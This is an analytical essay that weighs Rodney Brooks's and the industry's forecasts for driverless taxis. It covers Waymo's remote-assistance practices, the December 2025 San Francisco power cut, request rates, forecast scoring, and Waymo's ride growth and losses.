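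Waymo opened the service to the public in October 2020, which removed one of those reasons. In January 2021 Brooks's main reason was the remote staff. Waymo had told a reporter that the cars still had "remote overseers," and would not say whether each oversaw more than one car. In January 2022 Brooks added that Waymo gave very few rides and sometimes sent a person out to take over a car. He marked the fixed-stop forecast correct.

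Brooks dropped the objection for the next year. After three Cruise rides in San Francisco in May 2022, he called the company's service "truly driverless." In 2021 he had urged reporters to ask every company whether a remote person could monitor or direct its cars, but he seems to have assumed that the answer for Cruise was no. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff regularly helped its cars. Brooks (2024) wrote that he was embarrassed that Cruise had fooled him, and that he would assume Waymo's staff did the same until the company clearly denied it.

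By January 2025, Brooks had conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the free-choice service he had forecast, eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he wrote that there were "humans in the loop" and that the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped. After two dozen more rides that year, he still complained that Waymo decided where to pick him up and rarely dropped him right at his house.

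### Did the Phoenix service come too early?

If Waymo's service near Phoenix counts, the fixed-stop forecast was wrong by either date. Brooks's best defense is that he wrote "a major US city," and Waymo's first public zone covered only part of the suburbs. One of those suburbs, Chandler, is among the 100 biggest US cities, the group Brooks used for his fifty-city forecast. But that forecast is in the same table and is worded differently, so he probably meant something narrower by "major." Cruise and Waymo both began giving members of the public driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, which fits even his original date. The fixed-stop forecast can therefore stand whether or not cars that use remote help count as driverless.

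Brooks can be right about the free-choice forecast only if remote help disqualifies Waymo's service in San Francisco. San Francisco is a major city, and Waymo opened to everyone there in June 2024, seven and a half years before 2032.

### What happens when a Waymo asks for help

Suppose a Waymo comes to a street that a road crew has half closed, and the software can't tell whether it may go through.

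1. The car sends a request. Until then nobody has been watching it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the remote staff do not monitor any car continuously, and for that reason the company rejects a comparison with the dispatchers who follow an airliner throughout its flight.
2. An agent in one of four centers receives the request and looks at images from the car's cameras. Two of the centers are in Arizona and Michigan and two are in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).
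3. The agent answers the car's question or suggests what to do. Brooks gives the examples of telling a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, or to turn left when it has been trying to turn right.
4. The software accepts or rejects the advice. If it accepts, it does all the steering and braking itself.

Signal delay would make it risky for the agents abroad to do more than advise. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an American center, and 250 milliseconds if the center is overseas. An agent in the Philippines therefore sees the street a quarter of a second late, and the reply takes another quarter of a second to get back, not counting the time to think. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. An agent can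 still safely tell the car whether a street is closed, but the software has to react if a child runs into the road.

Waymo makes one exception for its Event Response Team, which works only in the United States, handles crashes and emergencies, and can move a car that has stopped. Tesla allows more. It told the senator's office that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

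While a car waits for an answer from remote staff, its software remains in control. The software may solve the problem before anyone looks at it, as often happened at Cruise. If the connection fails or becomes too slow, several companies' cars pull over and stop. The companies argue that the cars are therefore safe without remote staff. Markey's office objects that pulling over works only if the car can reach the side of the road without advice.

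The companies also told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an agent. The agents evidently have some influence over how the cars drive, even though they never touch the controls.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

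During the San Francisco power cut, so many Waymos sent requests to remote agents at once that the agents could not keep up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. The outage started small late on a Saturday morning and had spread across large parts of the city by nightfall. Early in its deployment, Waymo had programmed its cars to request confirmation at some dark traffic lights as a precaution, and by its account this had worked well during smaller outages. This time, Waymo suspended the service in the area, ordered its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in stages.

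Brooks concluded that Waymo clearly had too few people on duty. Judging by the daily total, the timing of the requests seems to have mattered as well. If each of the 7,000 or so crossings at dark signals had required a one-minute answer from an agent, the work would have come to about 117 hours. The 70 or so agents Waymo had on duty two months later could have finished it in an hour and 40 minutes. But they would also have had other cities to look after, the requests came in a rush, and the total leaves out any cars that never got across.

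Both sides can cite this case. The cars mostly did not need a person's skill, since the software already had the right rule for dark signals and Waymo could respond by having it send fewer requests to remote staff. That day, though, cars waited for staff who were too busy to answer, without driving on or moving out of the way. A Level 4 car is supposed to come to a safe stop by itself, and a stop at a dark intersection is hardly safe if it blocks an ambulance.

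### How often the cars ask

The most detailed figures come from Cruise. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 workers per car and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Brooks reproduces the reply that Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, posted the next day. Vogt said the mileage figure measured how often a car opened a session with the staff. He said many sessions ended before anyone looked, many others were quick requests for permission to proceed, and the cars received help 2 to 4 percent of the time. He believed the 1.5 workers included people who cleaned and charged the cars.

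The newspaper's figures and Vogt's are compatible, although the newspaper's make the cars seem much more dependent on help. A car that averages 12 miles an hour and opens a session every four miles will open three an hour. If it receives help for 3 percent of that hour, or 108 seconds, the average session lasts 36 seconds.

Waymo has published how many remote agents it has on duty, but not how often they assist its cars. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The total staff must be much larger, since the center never closes and needs several shifts. The cars drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

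These numbers set a rough upper limit on how often the cars can get remote help. Seventy agents on duty day and night provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 10.6 seconds for each mile driven. If the average request took 30 seconds and the agents were never idle, they could answer at most about one request every 2.8 miles. The agents are presumably idle some of the time, so the true rate should be lower, but it could be once in six miles or once in a thousand. Brooks's estimate of once every few miles remains possible.

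On 3 February 2026, Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how many times per mile or per trip their staff assisted the cars, and how often this changed what a car was going to do. All seven refused to give a figure. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, which works with transit authorities, replied that companies measure these things differently, so comparing their numbers could mislead people. That is a fair point, because a company that sets its cars to request help even when uncertainty is slight will report more requests than a less careful one. This is a good reason to agree on a common measure, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing.

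California's yearly disengagement reports cover test cars with safety drivers and record how often the driver took over or the automation switched off. They do not measure how often a taxi with nobody at the wheel sends remote staff a request for advice.

### What did "driverless" mean in 2018?

Brooks argues that the companies promised cars that would drive themselves, and that Waymo has delivered something less. He has a point about disclosure, since he and everyone he talked to in San Francisco in 2023 thought the cars were fully autonomous. He also points to the cost of paying the remote staff.

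Waymo's staff numbers weaken the argument about cost, at least for remote advice. Seventy agents can spend no more than about 106 seconds on each ride. Waymo's cars drive about ten miles per ride, including the miles without a passenger, which would take a human driver half an hour at an average of 20 miles an hour. Advice therefore takes at most about 6 percent of the labor that the company saves. Brooks also counts customer agents and the gig workers who close doors, and in January he mentioned the people who clean the cars and plug them in. An Uber driver does most of these jobs for the price of the fare. Waymo hasn't published how many people its service needs in total, so Brooks could still be right that the business will struggle, but the cars would still be driverless.

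Brooks's January 2018 post counts against him. In it, he welcomed the "actual unoccupied cars" that Waymo had just put on the roads around Phoenix, and repeated a joke that they were the first "driverless driverless cars." He contrasted driverless operation with having a hired driver on board and did not mention remote staff. He must have known about them, because Templeton had brought up control centers in their 2017 exchange.

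Brooks later became stricter. In 2019 he excluded cars that someone was operating remotely, which Waymo's agents do not do. By 2021 he was excluding cars with any remote overseer, and in 2022 he wrote that "self driving" had meant in 2018 that there was "no one in the loop at a company office." He had been using versions of this rule for years by 2025, so he did not invent it then to rescue the free-choice forecast, but he never included it in the forecast itself.

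In January 2026 Brooks also appealed to the SAE scale, writing that people in 2018 had understood "self driving" to mean Level 4 and that cars with remote helpers fall somewhat short of it. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry program affiliated with SAE, took a different view in its November 2023 guide to remote assistance. As Interiano summarizes the guide, staff may give information or advice, but the automated system decides how to carry out each maneuver and remains responsible for it. By this standard, a taxi that takes advice can still be Level 4.

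The guide is not neutral evidence, because Aurora says it led the work on it and the consortium published it less than four weeks after the news about Cruise. But SAE had already separated remote assistance from remote driving in the 2021 edition of its scale, so the companies did not make up the distinction to excuse Cruise. The transportation writer Andrew Miller sides with the companies. After a Waymo executive testified about the remote staff at a Senate hearing in February 2026, three people wrote to Miller as though the company had confessed to something. Miller (2026) argued in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* that people should get used to discussing the partnership between humans and automated cars.

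When Brooks called his fifty-city forecast early in July 2026, he counted Waymo's taxis as driverless even though they call on remote staff. If they count toward fifty cities, they should also count in one. Yet in the same post he cited Waymo's remote staff as an example of why he still wanted to "claim accuracy" for forecasts of events that seemed to have happened sooner than he predicted.

### The two forecasts under each definition

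| What "driverless" requires | Fixed stops (NET 2021, originally 2022) | Free choice of stops (NET 2032) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody drives, in the car or remotely | Right, unless Phoenix's suburbs count as a major city | Wrong by about eight years |
| Nobody drives, and staff rarely give advice | Right, unless the suburbs count and Waymo's cars rarely needed advice in 2020 | Depends on a rate that Waymo has not published |
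| Nobody drives or ever gives advice | Right | Not wrong so far |

The definition in the top row is closest to what Brooks wrote in 2018. By that definition, he was right about the fixed-stop service but off by eight years on the free-choice one. He has admitted that Waymo's service feels like the one he described. He could still argue that it doesn't offer a truly free choice, because its cars sometimes stop down the street from where the passenger wants to be, but a short walk is a small difference compared with an eight-year error.

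For people who would allow occasional advice, the most useful figure would be a version of what Markey requested, the number of times per 1,000 miles that a car changed its plan on an agent's advice or stood still until an agent answered. This would exclude requests that the car resolved by itself while still moving. Waymo drives about ten miles per ride, so a rate of once per 1,000 miles would mean that staff affected about one ride in a hundred, and most people would probably call that driverless. At once every five miles, staff would affect the average ride twice, and Brooks would have a much better case. Under the strictest definition, even one answer a year would disqualify the service, so no published rate above zero could prove Brooks wrong.

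## Whether the skeptics forecast better than the industry

If Waymo's San Francisco taxis count as driverless, Brooks's date for driverless taxis that let riders choose where to be picked up and dropped off was more than seven years too late, while some companies had promised driverless taxis years too early. It helps to compare the accuracy of these forecasts separately from their calibration.

Accuracy is how close a predicted date came to the real one. Someone who said 2021 for a service that opened in 2024 was off by three years. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events he calls 70 percent likely will happen. A carmaker whose dates are always a year early is fairly accurate, but its chief executive is badly calibrated if he calls every date certain.

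Hardly anyone stated a probability for driverless cars, so calibration can seldom be measured. Some forecasters expressed their confidence in words instead. In March 2025 the blogger Tomás Pueyo predicted that robotaxis would replace human taxi drivers between 2025 and 2027. Changing Lanes' *Contra Pueyo on Robotaxis* (2025), a reply from a transportation newsletter, called this "ludicrously soon" and added that even a faster rollout would "certainly" be confined to the Sunbelt. Waymo opened in Denver, outside the Sunbelt, 18 months later. The writer was wrong to be certain in this case, but it would take dozens more such predictions to measure how often the writer's certainties fail.

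### What the industry promised

Brooks has shown his readers the same chart of industry predictions for years. He copied it on 27 March 2017 from a website that collected forecasts of when driverless cars would reach the market, and he says it covers Level 4 and Level 5. In January 2026 he wrote that the dates for 18 of the 20 predictions had passed and that none had come true, even late.

Brooks's totals have varied. In January 2022 he counted 17 of 23 predictions as due. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (Brooks, 2025) added one failure for 2024 and listed three more predictions for 2025, which would make 21 of 23. Both counts leave two predictions open, so the discrepancy doesn't affect his claim that everything due had failed.

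The forecasts below, which can be used to test that claim, come from Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, the website Brooks used. In the last column, Waymo's Phoenix service of October 2020 counts as the first driverless service, and "if hire counts" means that a car is "on the market" if people can ride in it as a taxi.

| Who, and when | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Google's driverless cars on the market by 2018 | 21 months late, if hire counts |
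| Justin Rattner, Intel, 2012 | Driverless cars available within ten years | On time, if hire counts |
| Andy Palmer, Nissan, 2013 | Cars for consumers that drive themselves in city traffic by 2020 | Has not happened |
| Dieter Zetsche, Daimler, 2014 | Fully autonomous cars, perhaps with no steering wheel, "could" be on the market by 2025 | Not for sale; Zoox gave free rides in such cars in 2025 |
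| Wolfgang Epple, Jaguar Land Rover, 2014 | Fully autonomous driving for the company's cars within ten years | Only in Jaguars that Waymo had converted |
| Stefan Moser, Audi, 2014 | The next A8 sedan, in 2017, would drive itself | Has not happened |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | Fully autonomous Teslas ready by 2018, legal one to three years later | Not in customers' cars |
| Raj Nair, Ford, 2016 | Level 4 cars on the market by 2020 | On time, if hire counts |
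| Johann Jungwirth, Volkswagen, 2016 | First self-driving cars on the market by 2019 | Nine months late, if hire counts |
| Richard Holman, General Motors, 2016 | Most of the industry expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020 or sooner | On time |
| Harald Krueger, BMW, 2016 | A self-driving electric BMW in 2021 | Did not happen |
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | Ford cars with no steering wheel or pedals, for taxi fleets, by 2021 | Did not happen |
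| nuTonomy, a robotaxi start-up, 2016 | Taxis in Singapore by 2018 and in ten cities worldwide by 2020 | Did not happen |

Companies' predictions about their own products mostly failed. Google is the main exception, since Brin's cars arrived, though late and as taxis. Executives did better when they predicted that somebody would have driverless cars. Holman, Nair, Rattner and Jungwirth were each right, or nearly right, because Waymo succeeded.

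Rattner's forecast seems to be missing from the chart. In January 2021 Brooks wrote that after 2021 the next forecast on the chart was due in 2024, so it can't have included one for 2022. He also said that a couple of predictions at the end of the web page hadn't fit on his slide, and Rattner's is near the end of the page.

Brooks would say that Waymo's Phoenix service doesn't make any of these forecasts correct, because it relied on remote staff and, according to him, Waymo was aiming for only 100 rides a week by the end of 2020. The small scale is a fair reason to call a 2020 forecast premature, but it doesn't support his January 2026 statement that nothing on the list had happened *yet*, because Waymo was by then carrying passengers in five metropolitan areas. That statement is true only if services that use remote help don't count.

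Other forecasts are hard to judge because companies used "autonomous" to mean different things. According to Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road*, Toyota's goal for 2020 was a car that could get on and off the highway and change lanes without driver input. Such a car is only Level 2 if the driver has to keep watching.

Google made the industry's most accurate forecast in 2015. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* reports that the company expected a finished driverless product in five years. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix five years later. The same article reports that Brin promised in 2012 that the cars would be available to *everyone* in five years. Availability to everyone is a different event from reaching the market by 2018, and it still hasn't happened.

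### The same events side by side

A fair comparison needs forecasts of the same event. In the next table, a minus sign means the predicted date was too early and a plus sign means it was too late. A prediction of "by 2021" is counted as the end of that year, and a NET (no earlier than) date as 1 January. The companies' dates are measured against the first service or car from anyone, which is generous to companies that never delivered their own.

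| Forecast | Date given | Error in years |
|---|---|---|
| **Robotaxis with free choice of stops in part of a major city (San Francisco, June 2024)** | | |
| nuTonomy, 2016, for Singapore | By 2018 | −5.5 |
| Ford, 2016 | By 2021 | −2.5 |
| Brooks, 2018 | NET 2032 | +7.5 or more |
| **Robotaxis in ten US cities (24 February 2026)** | | |
| nuTonomy, 2016, for ten cities worldwide | By 2020 | −5.1 |
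| Christiano, 2016, at 60% | By July 2023 | −2.6 |
| Brooks, 2018 | NET 2025 | Held; −1.1 if read as a date |
| Christiano, 2023, for ten of the 50 largest cities | End of January 2026 | −0.1 |
| Waymo, by January 2026 | By the end of 2026 | +0.9 |
| **A private car that drives itself anywhere (none by December 2026)** | | |
| Audi, 2014 | 2017 | −8.9 or worse |
| Musk, 2015 | By 2018 | −7.9 or worse |
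| Nissan, 2013 | By 2020 | −5.9 or worse |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2014 | By October 2024 | −2.2 or worse |
| Litman, 2026 | Late 2020s | Open |
| Shladover, 2016 | 2075 | Open |

Ford's date for the first event was five years closer than Brooks's. If the San Francisco service dates from 2022, when it took its first selected riders, Ford was within a year and Brooks was off by more than nine. Someone who read Ford's announcement in 2016 would have had a better idea of when driverless taxis would reach a big city than someone who read Brooks in 2018. Ford deserves little credit as a company, though, since it spent heavily and never opened a service.

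For ten cities, however, Brooks forecast better than nuTonomy. The milestone was not reached before the earliest date he gave, while nuTonomy's date was more than five years too early, even though it counted cities anywhere in the world. The last industry forecast, Waymo's promise to open in five more cities during 2026, was too cautious. All five were open by 24 February, ten months ahead of the deadline, but Waymo had made the promise only months in advance, when it was already preparing the cities.

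On the third event, every carmaker whose date has passed has been wrong so far. Some of them may have had an easier car in mind than one that goes anywhere. Carlos Ghosn of Nissan distinguished between an autonomous car for city conditions in 2020 and the driverless car, "probably" in 2025, according to VentureBeat's *Self-driving car timeline for 11 top automakers*. The distinction doesn't help him, since nobody sells even a Level 4 car to the public. The skeptics have done better on this event so far, but their own dates for it haven't arrived. If a Level 5 car went on sale in 2035, Nissan's forecast would have been 14 years too early and Shladover's 40 years too late.

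Someone who keeps moving the date can also look more accurate than he is. Brooks counted 2024 as the eleventh year in a row in which Musk had promised the same driverless milestone for the following year. Suppose the milestone arrives 12 years after the first promised date. If someone said "next year" every year, his first forecast would be 12 years too early and his last would be right, for an average error of six years. Someone who made only the first forecast would be off by 12 years. The table avoids this problem by using one dated forecast from Musk.

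### Engineers, insurers and market analysts

People outside the carmakers and the skeptics also published forecasts. Expert members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers estimated in 2012 that up to 75 percent of vehicles would be autonomous in 2040, according to Driverless Future. Because they said "up to", any lower number would also fit their estimate. Even if owners replaced 7 percent of all cars a year and scrapped only human-driven ones, every new car would have to be driverless from about 2030 for the share to reach 75 percent by 2040. Litman expects only 10 to 20 percent of cars in use to be driverless in the 2040s. The engineers' estimate was much closer to the industry's optimistic forecasts than to the skeptics' forecasts.

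Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, was more cautious. In February 2013 he guessed that truly autonomous vehicles would take 15 to 20 years to "populate" American roads, which means between 2028 and 2033. The few thousand driverless taxis in 15 metropolitan areas are too few to meet that description, but they could be much more common by 2033. His forecast may turn out to be the best of the early ones, partly because "populate" is so vague.

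Market analysts made the largest forecasts. The World Economic Forum's *When will there be a self-driving car in your driveway?* (2017) repeated Business Insider's estimate of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. Billington's *Autonomous vehicle market forecast* (2018) reported that the research firm Global Market Insights expected the market to exceed 60 million autonomous cars by 2024. Sixty million is about 15,000 times the number of cars in Waymo's fleet in September 2026.

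The research firm must have been counting more than driverless cars, presumably including cars with driver assistance. It also expected growth of 45 percent a year. If that rate applies to the number of cars, the total would grow about ninefold in six years, so its forecast of 60 million in 2024 implies more than 6 million autonomous cars in 2018. No company was selling a driverless car that year. A reader who took the figure as a forecast of driverless cars would have been badly misled.

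The closest thing to a survey about robotaxis is Paul Christiano's (2023) account of conversations he had around the time of his 2016 bets. He recalled that giving even a 30 percent chance of robotaxis in ten cities by July 2023 would have made him more optimistic than a large majority of the people he talked to. They were right about that date, and more cautious than the carmakers and market analysts. But they were people he happened to know, he reported their views seven years later, and he didn't record each person's probability estimate.

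### Scoring a probability

Christiano's own 60 percent forecast can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Fewer than ten cities had robotaxis by July 2023, so his forecast scores (0.6 − 0) squared, or 0.36. That is worse than a forecast of 50 percent, which scores 0.25 whatever happens.

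| Forecast for July 2023 | Score, as it turned out | Score if it had happened | Average score if the true chance was 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

The 10 percent forecaster's low score in the second column doesn't by itself show skill, because anyone who says 10 percent gets 0.01 whenever the event doesn't happen, whether or not 10 percent was a sensible estimate.

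The last column shows the average score each forecast would get over many repeats of the same seven years if the true chance were 35 percent, the middle of the 30 to 40 percent range that Christiano later thought reasonable. The 10 percent forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so its average is 0.35 × 0.81 + 0.65 × 0.01 = 0.29. The 60 percent forecast has the same average. If the true chance was 35 percent, then, Christiano was right to call the two forecasts about equally unreasonable, and the large gap between them in the second column was luck.

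It takes many questions to tell luck from judgment. A forecaster who says 10 percent gains 0.08 on one who says 30 percent each time an event fails to happen, and loses 0.32 each time one happens. Over a long series, saying 10 percent therefore scores better only if fewer than one in five of the events happen. A short series can easily mislead. If five unrelated events each have a 35 percent chance, none of them will happen about 12 percent of the time, and the forecaster who said 10 percent will have scored better on all five with a poor estimate.

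Questions about driverless cars are also related to one another. Whatever kept Waymo out of a tenth city in 2023 also affected forecasts about the fifth city and total rides. Adding those questions would add to Christiano's bad scores but give a judge little more evidence.

Christiano also wrote that he had missed about equally often in both directions across his many AI predictions. If so, he had no general lean toward optimism or pessimism, but he could still be badly calibrated. Someone who gives 95 percent to events that happen 60 percent of the time, and 5 percent to events that happen 40 percent of the time, also misses equally in both directions.

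### Are "no earlier than" dates too safe?

A defender of the industry could object that comparing their failures is unfair, because Brooks's floor dates were much safer than an executive's deadline, which fails if anything goes wrong.

The objection is partly right, but Brooks could have chosen safer dates. If he had written "no earlier than 2050" beside every taxi forecast, he would already be wrong about the fixed-stop service, free choice of stops and, on the usual count, ten cities. He instead chose 2021 for the fixed-stop service and 2025 for ten cities, and both dates were within about two years of the actual ones. His forecast for free choice of stops shows that a "no earlier than" date can still be far too late.

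Brooks's car table offers a rough check on his confidence. Eleven of the rows about driverless cars have a floor date, and seven of those are settled. Six held, and one failed if San Francisco counts. If Brooks had been 90 percent sure of each floor, the expected number of failures would be 0.7, close to the one observed. But if he had been only 70 percent sure, he would still have had one failure or none about a third of the time. Seven rows are too few to distinguish a very confident forecaster from a moderately confident one, even if they are treated as independent, which they aren't. Without the three successes about lanes and garages that nobody was seriously trying to build, he was right three times out of four.

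Brooks also wrote in January 2024 that in 2018 he had expected none of the chart's predictions to come true by their dates, and that he was "batting 17 out of 17." Rejecting a deadline is riskier than setting an earliest date, and it makes the comparison more even, because Brooks and the executives predicted opposite outcomes for the same deadlines. A generous reading of Holman's and Nair's forecasts would probably make him wrong on a couple of the 17. The others are still a strong record against the companies' dates, though much of it depends on the single judgment that the whole industry was in too much of a hurry.

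### Who gets remembered

Selection bias may also distort the comparison, because people quote the skeptics who turned out to be right and forget the ones who said that no car would ever drive itself through San Francisco. If a hundred people had guessed dates at random, a few would seem accurate by now.

Brooks's yearly reviews protect him fairly well against this charge, but the other skeptics are more exposed to it. Journalists and editors included them because they were quotable, and timing affected the choice. When the Los Angeles Times reported Brooks's scorecard in January 2024, California had just suspended Cruise, and the companies' promise of driverless cars by 2022 looked foolish. A journalist looking for a wise skeptic in September 2026, the month Waymo opened in four more metropolitan areas, might have picked someone else.

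The industry's list is selective too. Driverless Future collected predictions of when the cars would arrive, so it left out executives who refused to name a year, such as Gill Pratt, who said "many years" for Level 5. This makes the industry as a whole look more reckless than it was. But Brooks copied the list in March 2017, when most of the dates were still in the future, so he couldn't have picked predictions because they had failed.

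### What insiders believed

Perhaps the executives never believed their own dates. Christiano's three acquaintances who worked on self-driving cars thought even odds on ten cities by July 2023 were crazy. Posky (2017) reported in *Suppliers Say Automakers Are Just Guessing the Timeline for Self-Driving Cars* that carmakers' own suppliers were complaining in March 2017 that the dates were guesses, while Ford was promising 2021 and Audi and Nissan 2020. If so, the skeptics' forecasts were better than the dates the industry advertised, but no better than what its engineers believed.

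Some of these doubts were public, so anyone who read past the headlines could have found more careful forecasts than the ones on Brooks's chart. Jungwirth expected self-driving cars by 2019 but did not claim that they would be Volkswagens. Fields predicted in 2015 that someone would sell a fully autonomous car within five years but was reluctant to say that Ford would. BMW hoped for Level 4 or even Level 5 by 2021, but Autovista24's *BMW sees chance for full autonomy by 2021* reports that it was most confident of Level 3. Pratt had doubts about Level 5, even though Toyota was planning to be on its way to full autonomy from 2020, according to Axios' *The race to the finish for self-driving cars*.

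The companies' large investments don't prove that they believed their own forecasts, since a board could have approved the spending while privately agreeing with the skeptics about the date. Christiano pointed out that even a modest chance of success can justify a large investment. General Motors bought Cruise in 2016 for a reported $1 billion and gave it another $8.2 billion from 2017 to 2023. If General Motors thought Cruise had a one-in-five chance of success, $9.2 billion was a reasonable price for a business that would be worth more than $46 billion if it worked. In January 2026 Brooks reported that Waymo was considering selling shares to the public at a valuation of around $100 billion, more than twice that.

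If insiders did have private doubts, the skeptics' knowledge was less unusual than their record suggests. But those doubts don't make the published forecasts any more accurate. A city planner deciding in 2016 whether to build a parking garage could read that Ford would have driverless taxis by 2021, but had no way to learn what Christiano's three acquaintances thought.

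## Where the skeptics were wrong, and why

Public doubt about driverless cars was strongest between October 2022 and January 2024. In October 2022, Max Chafkin calculated in Bloomberg that the world had spent more than $100 billion developing the cars and had almost nothing to show for it. Cory Doctorow praised the article on his blog, Pluralistic, and added that "no one has come close to making an AV" (autonomous vehicle). In the Fortune article *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*, Oreskovic (2022) wrote that the technology couldn't really handle snow and that the industry was heading into a downturn. Nine days later, in the TechCrunch article *It's time to admit self-driving cars aren't going to happen*, Etherington (2022) gave up on the cars after years of being what he called "very optimistic."

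In January 2023 Brooks wrote that he was "no longer alone" in his skepticism and that belief in the cars' imminent arrival was fading. His remark in the same review about being "decades away from profitability" applied only to Cruise. A year later, after California had suspended Cruise, the Los Angeles Times suggested that skeptics might feel "ultimately validated." Brooks wrote that no self-driving cars were deployed and that the prospects for large-scale taxi services had arguably taken "a beating."

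Waymo had been selling driverless rides near Phoenix for two years when Doctorow and Etherington wrote. The service was so small that they could easily overlook it.

### How fast Waymo grew

Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, was giving 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and about 50,000 a week by May 2024. Cruise's crash and suspension came midway through that year. While people saw Cruise's failure as the end of the driverless car business, Waymo's weekly rides grew about fivefold.

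By late March 2026 the figure was 500,000, a tenfold increase in about 22 months. That is about 3.3 doublings, so Waymo's rides doubled every six or seven months on average, though growth slowed during that period.

| Date | Rides a week | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | About 5 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | Under 5 months |
| Late March 2026 | 500,000 | About 11 months |
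| November 2026 | "Over half a million" | Unknown, but much longer |

If rides had kept doubling every six or seven months after March, Waymo would have passed a million a week in October 2026. On 17 November a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million," according to FutureSearch, an automated forecasting service, and Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, had left the weekly figure out of its last two earnings calls. Waymo would probably have announced it if its rides had doubled. FutureSearch estimates the true number at between 550,000 and 700,000. Even at 700,000, rides would have been doubling only every 16 or 17 months since March.

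California supplies most of the rides, and its utilities commission publishes better data for the state. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a record of about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026. That was 50 percent more than a year earlier, a rate at which rides double about every 20 months, but only 8 percent more than in April. The same data suggest that Herger's guess of over 900,000 rides a week is too high. He started from 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area alone, but the whole state, including Los Angeles, had just over 1.5 million in its best month.

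In October Waymo was still aiming for a million rides a week by the end of the year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. With California at 357,000, the other states would have to provide about 640,000, up from what seems to have been about 170,000 in the spring. Ten of the 15 metropolitan areas are new this year, so growth outside California may be fast, but rides there would have to nearly quadruple from the spring level to meet the target.

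The skeptics of 2022 and 2023 failed to predict a period of very fast growth, but people who then assumed that growth would continue at the same rate were also wrong. eWeek, for example, estimated that at its 2023 to 2025 growth rate, Waymo would more than likely reach a million rides a week by early 2026.

### Losses

There is no sign that Waymo makes money. Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of several smaller businesses, under the name Other Bets. From July to September 2026, that division had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). The loss a year earlier was $1.43 billion.

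Waymo's share of the loss isn't public. If it was half, and the company gave about 500,000 rides a week, it lost about $150 per ride, although much of that would be the cost of developing the cars and opening new cities. The division's revenue rose only 8 percent in a year when Waymo's California rides rose 53 percent, so either Waymo earned less per ride or the division's other businesses shrank.

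The share of Waymo's California miles driven without a rider also rose, from 41.1 percent in the second quarter to 47.9 percent in the third. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing cars for new territory, but the data don't show which.

Investors are willing to wait for profits. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October it borrowed $5 billion, its first debt. The funding shows that lenders and shareholders expect driverless taxis to make money eventually, but in 2022 investors had just lost billions on the same expectation. A skeptic who said only that driverless taxis would be slow to make a profit has not been wrong so far.

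### Why they underestimated it

Etherington qualified his headline by saying that self-driving wouldn't happen "in our lifetimes" and at "any kind of omnipresent scale." The second caveat limits his prediction to something close to Level 5, and he may turn out to be right about that. But his headline was that self-driving cars weren't going to happen, and within four years anyone with the app could hail one in Houston. Doctorow's statement has the same fault. If only a car that drives everywhere counts, nobody had come close in 2022, and nobody has now. Gill Pratt avoided the mistake in 2017 by forecasting Level 4 and Level 5 separately, and his Level 4 forecast came true.

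Other skeptics were thinking of cars that people would buy. Litman's percentages are shares of sales and of cars in use, and Shladover ruled out backup systems because families couldn't afford them. Even Brooks, who did forecast taxis, specified for his ten-city prediction that people would also drive the cars. In 2018 he noted that "a key predictor" would be when the sensors got cheap enough to sit unused while a person drove. Their cost is an obstacle for a car that people sometimes drive, but a taxi that never has a human driver uses its sensors on every trip.

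A company that owns all its cars can also decide each day where they operate. When storms hit the Bay Area in late November 2026, Waymo paused its service there for about two days. A carmaker could hardly impose the same pause on a hundred thousand customers who had bought its cars to get to work.

Managed fleets can also share a remote staff, and Waymo's cars appear to need theirs less often than Brooks thought. The companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often they help their cars, but Waymo's California filings give part of the answer. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles and about four per 100 rides. That is roughly one stop every 200 miles, while Brooks estimated that cars needed help every few miles. The count may leave out advice to cars that were still moving, so it may not measure the same thing as his estimate. If it is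 nearly complete, though, most people would call the help rare, and Brooks was wrong to forecast that a free-choice service would not come before 2032, even by a definition that allows only occasional advice.

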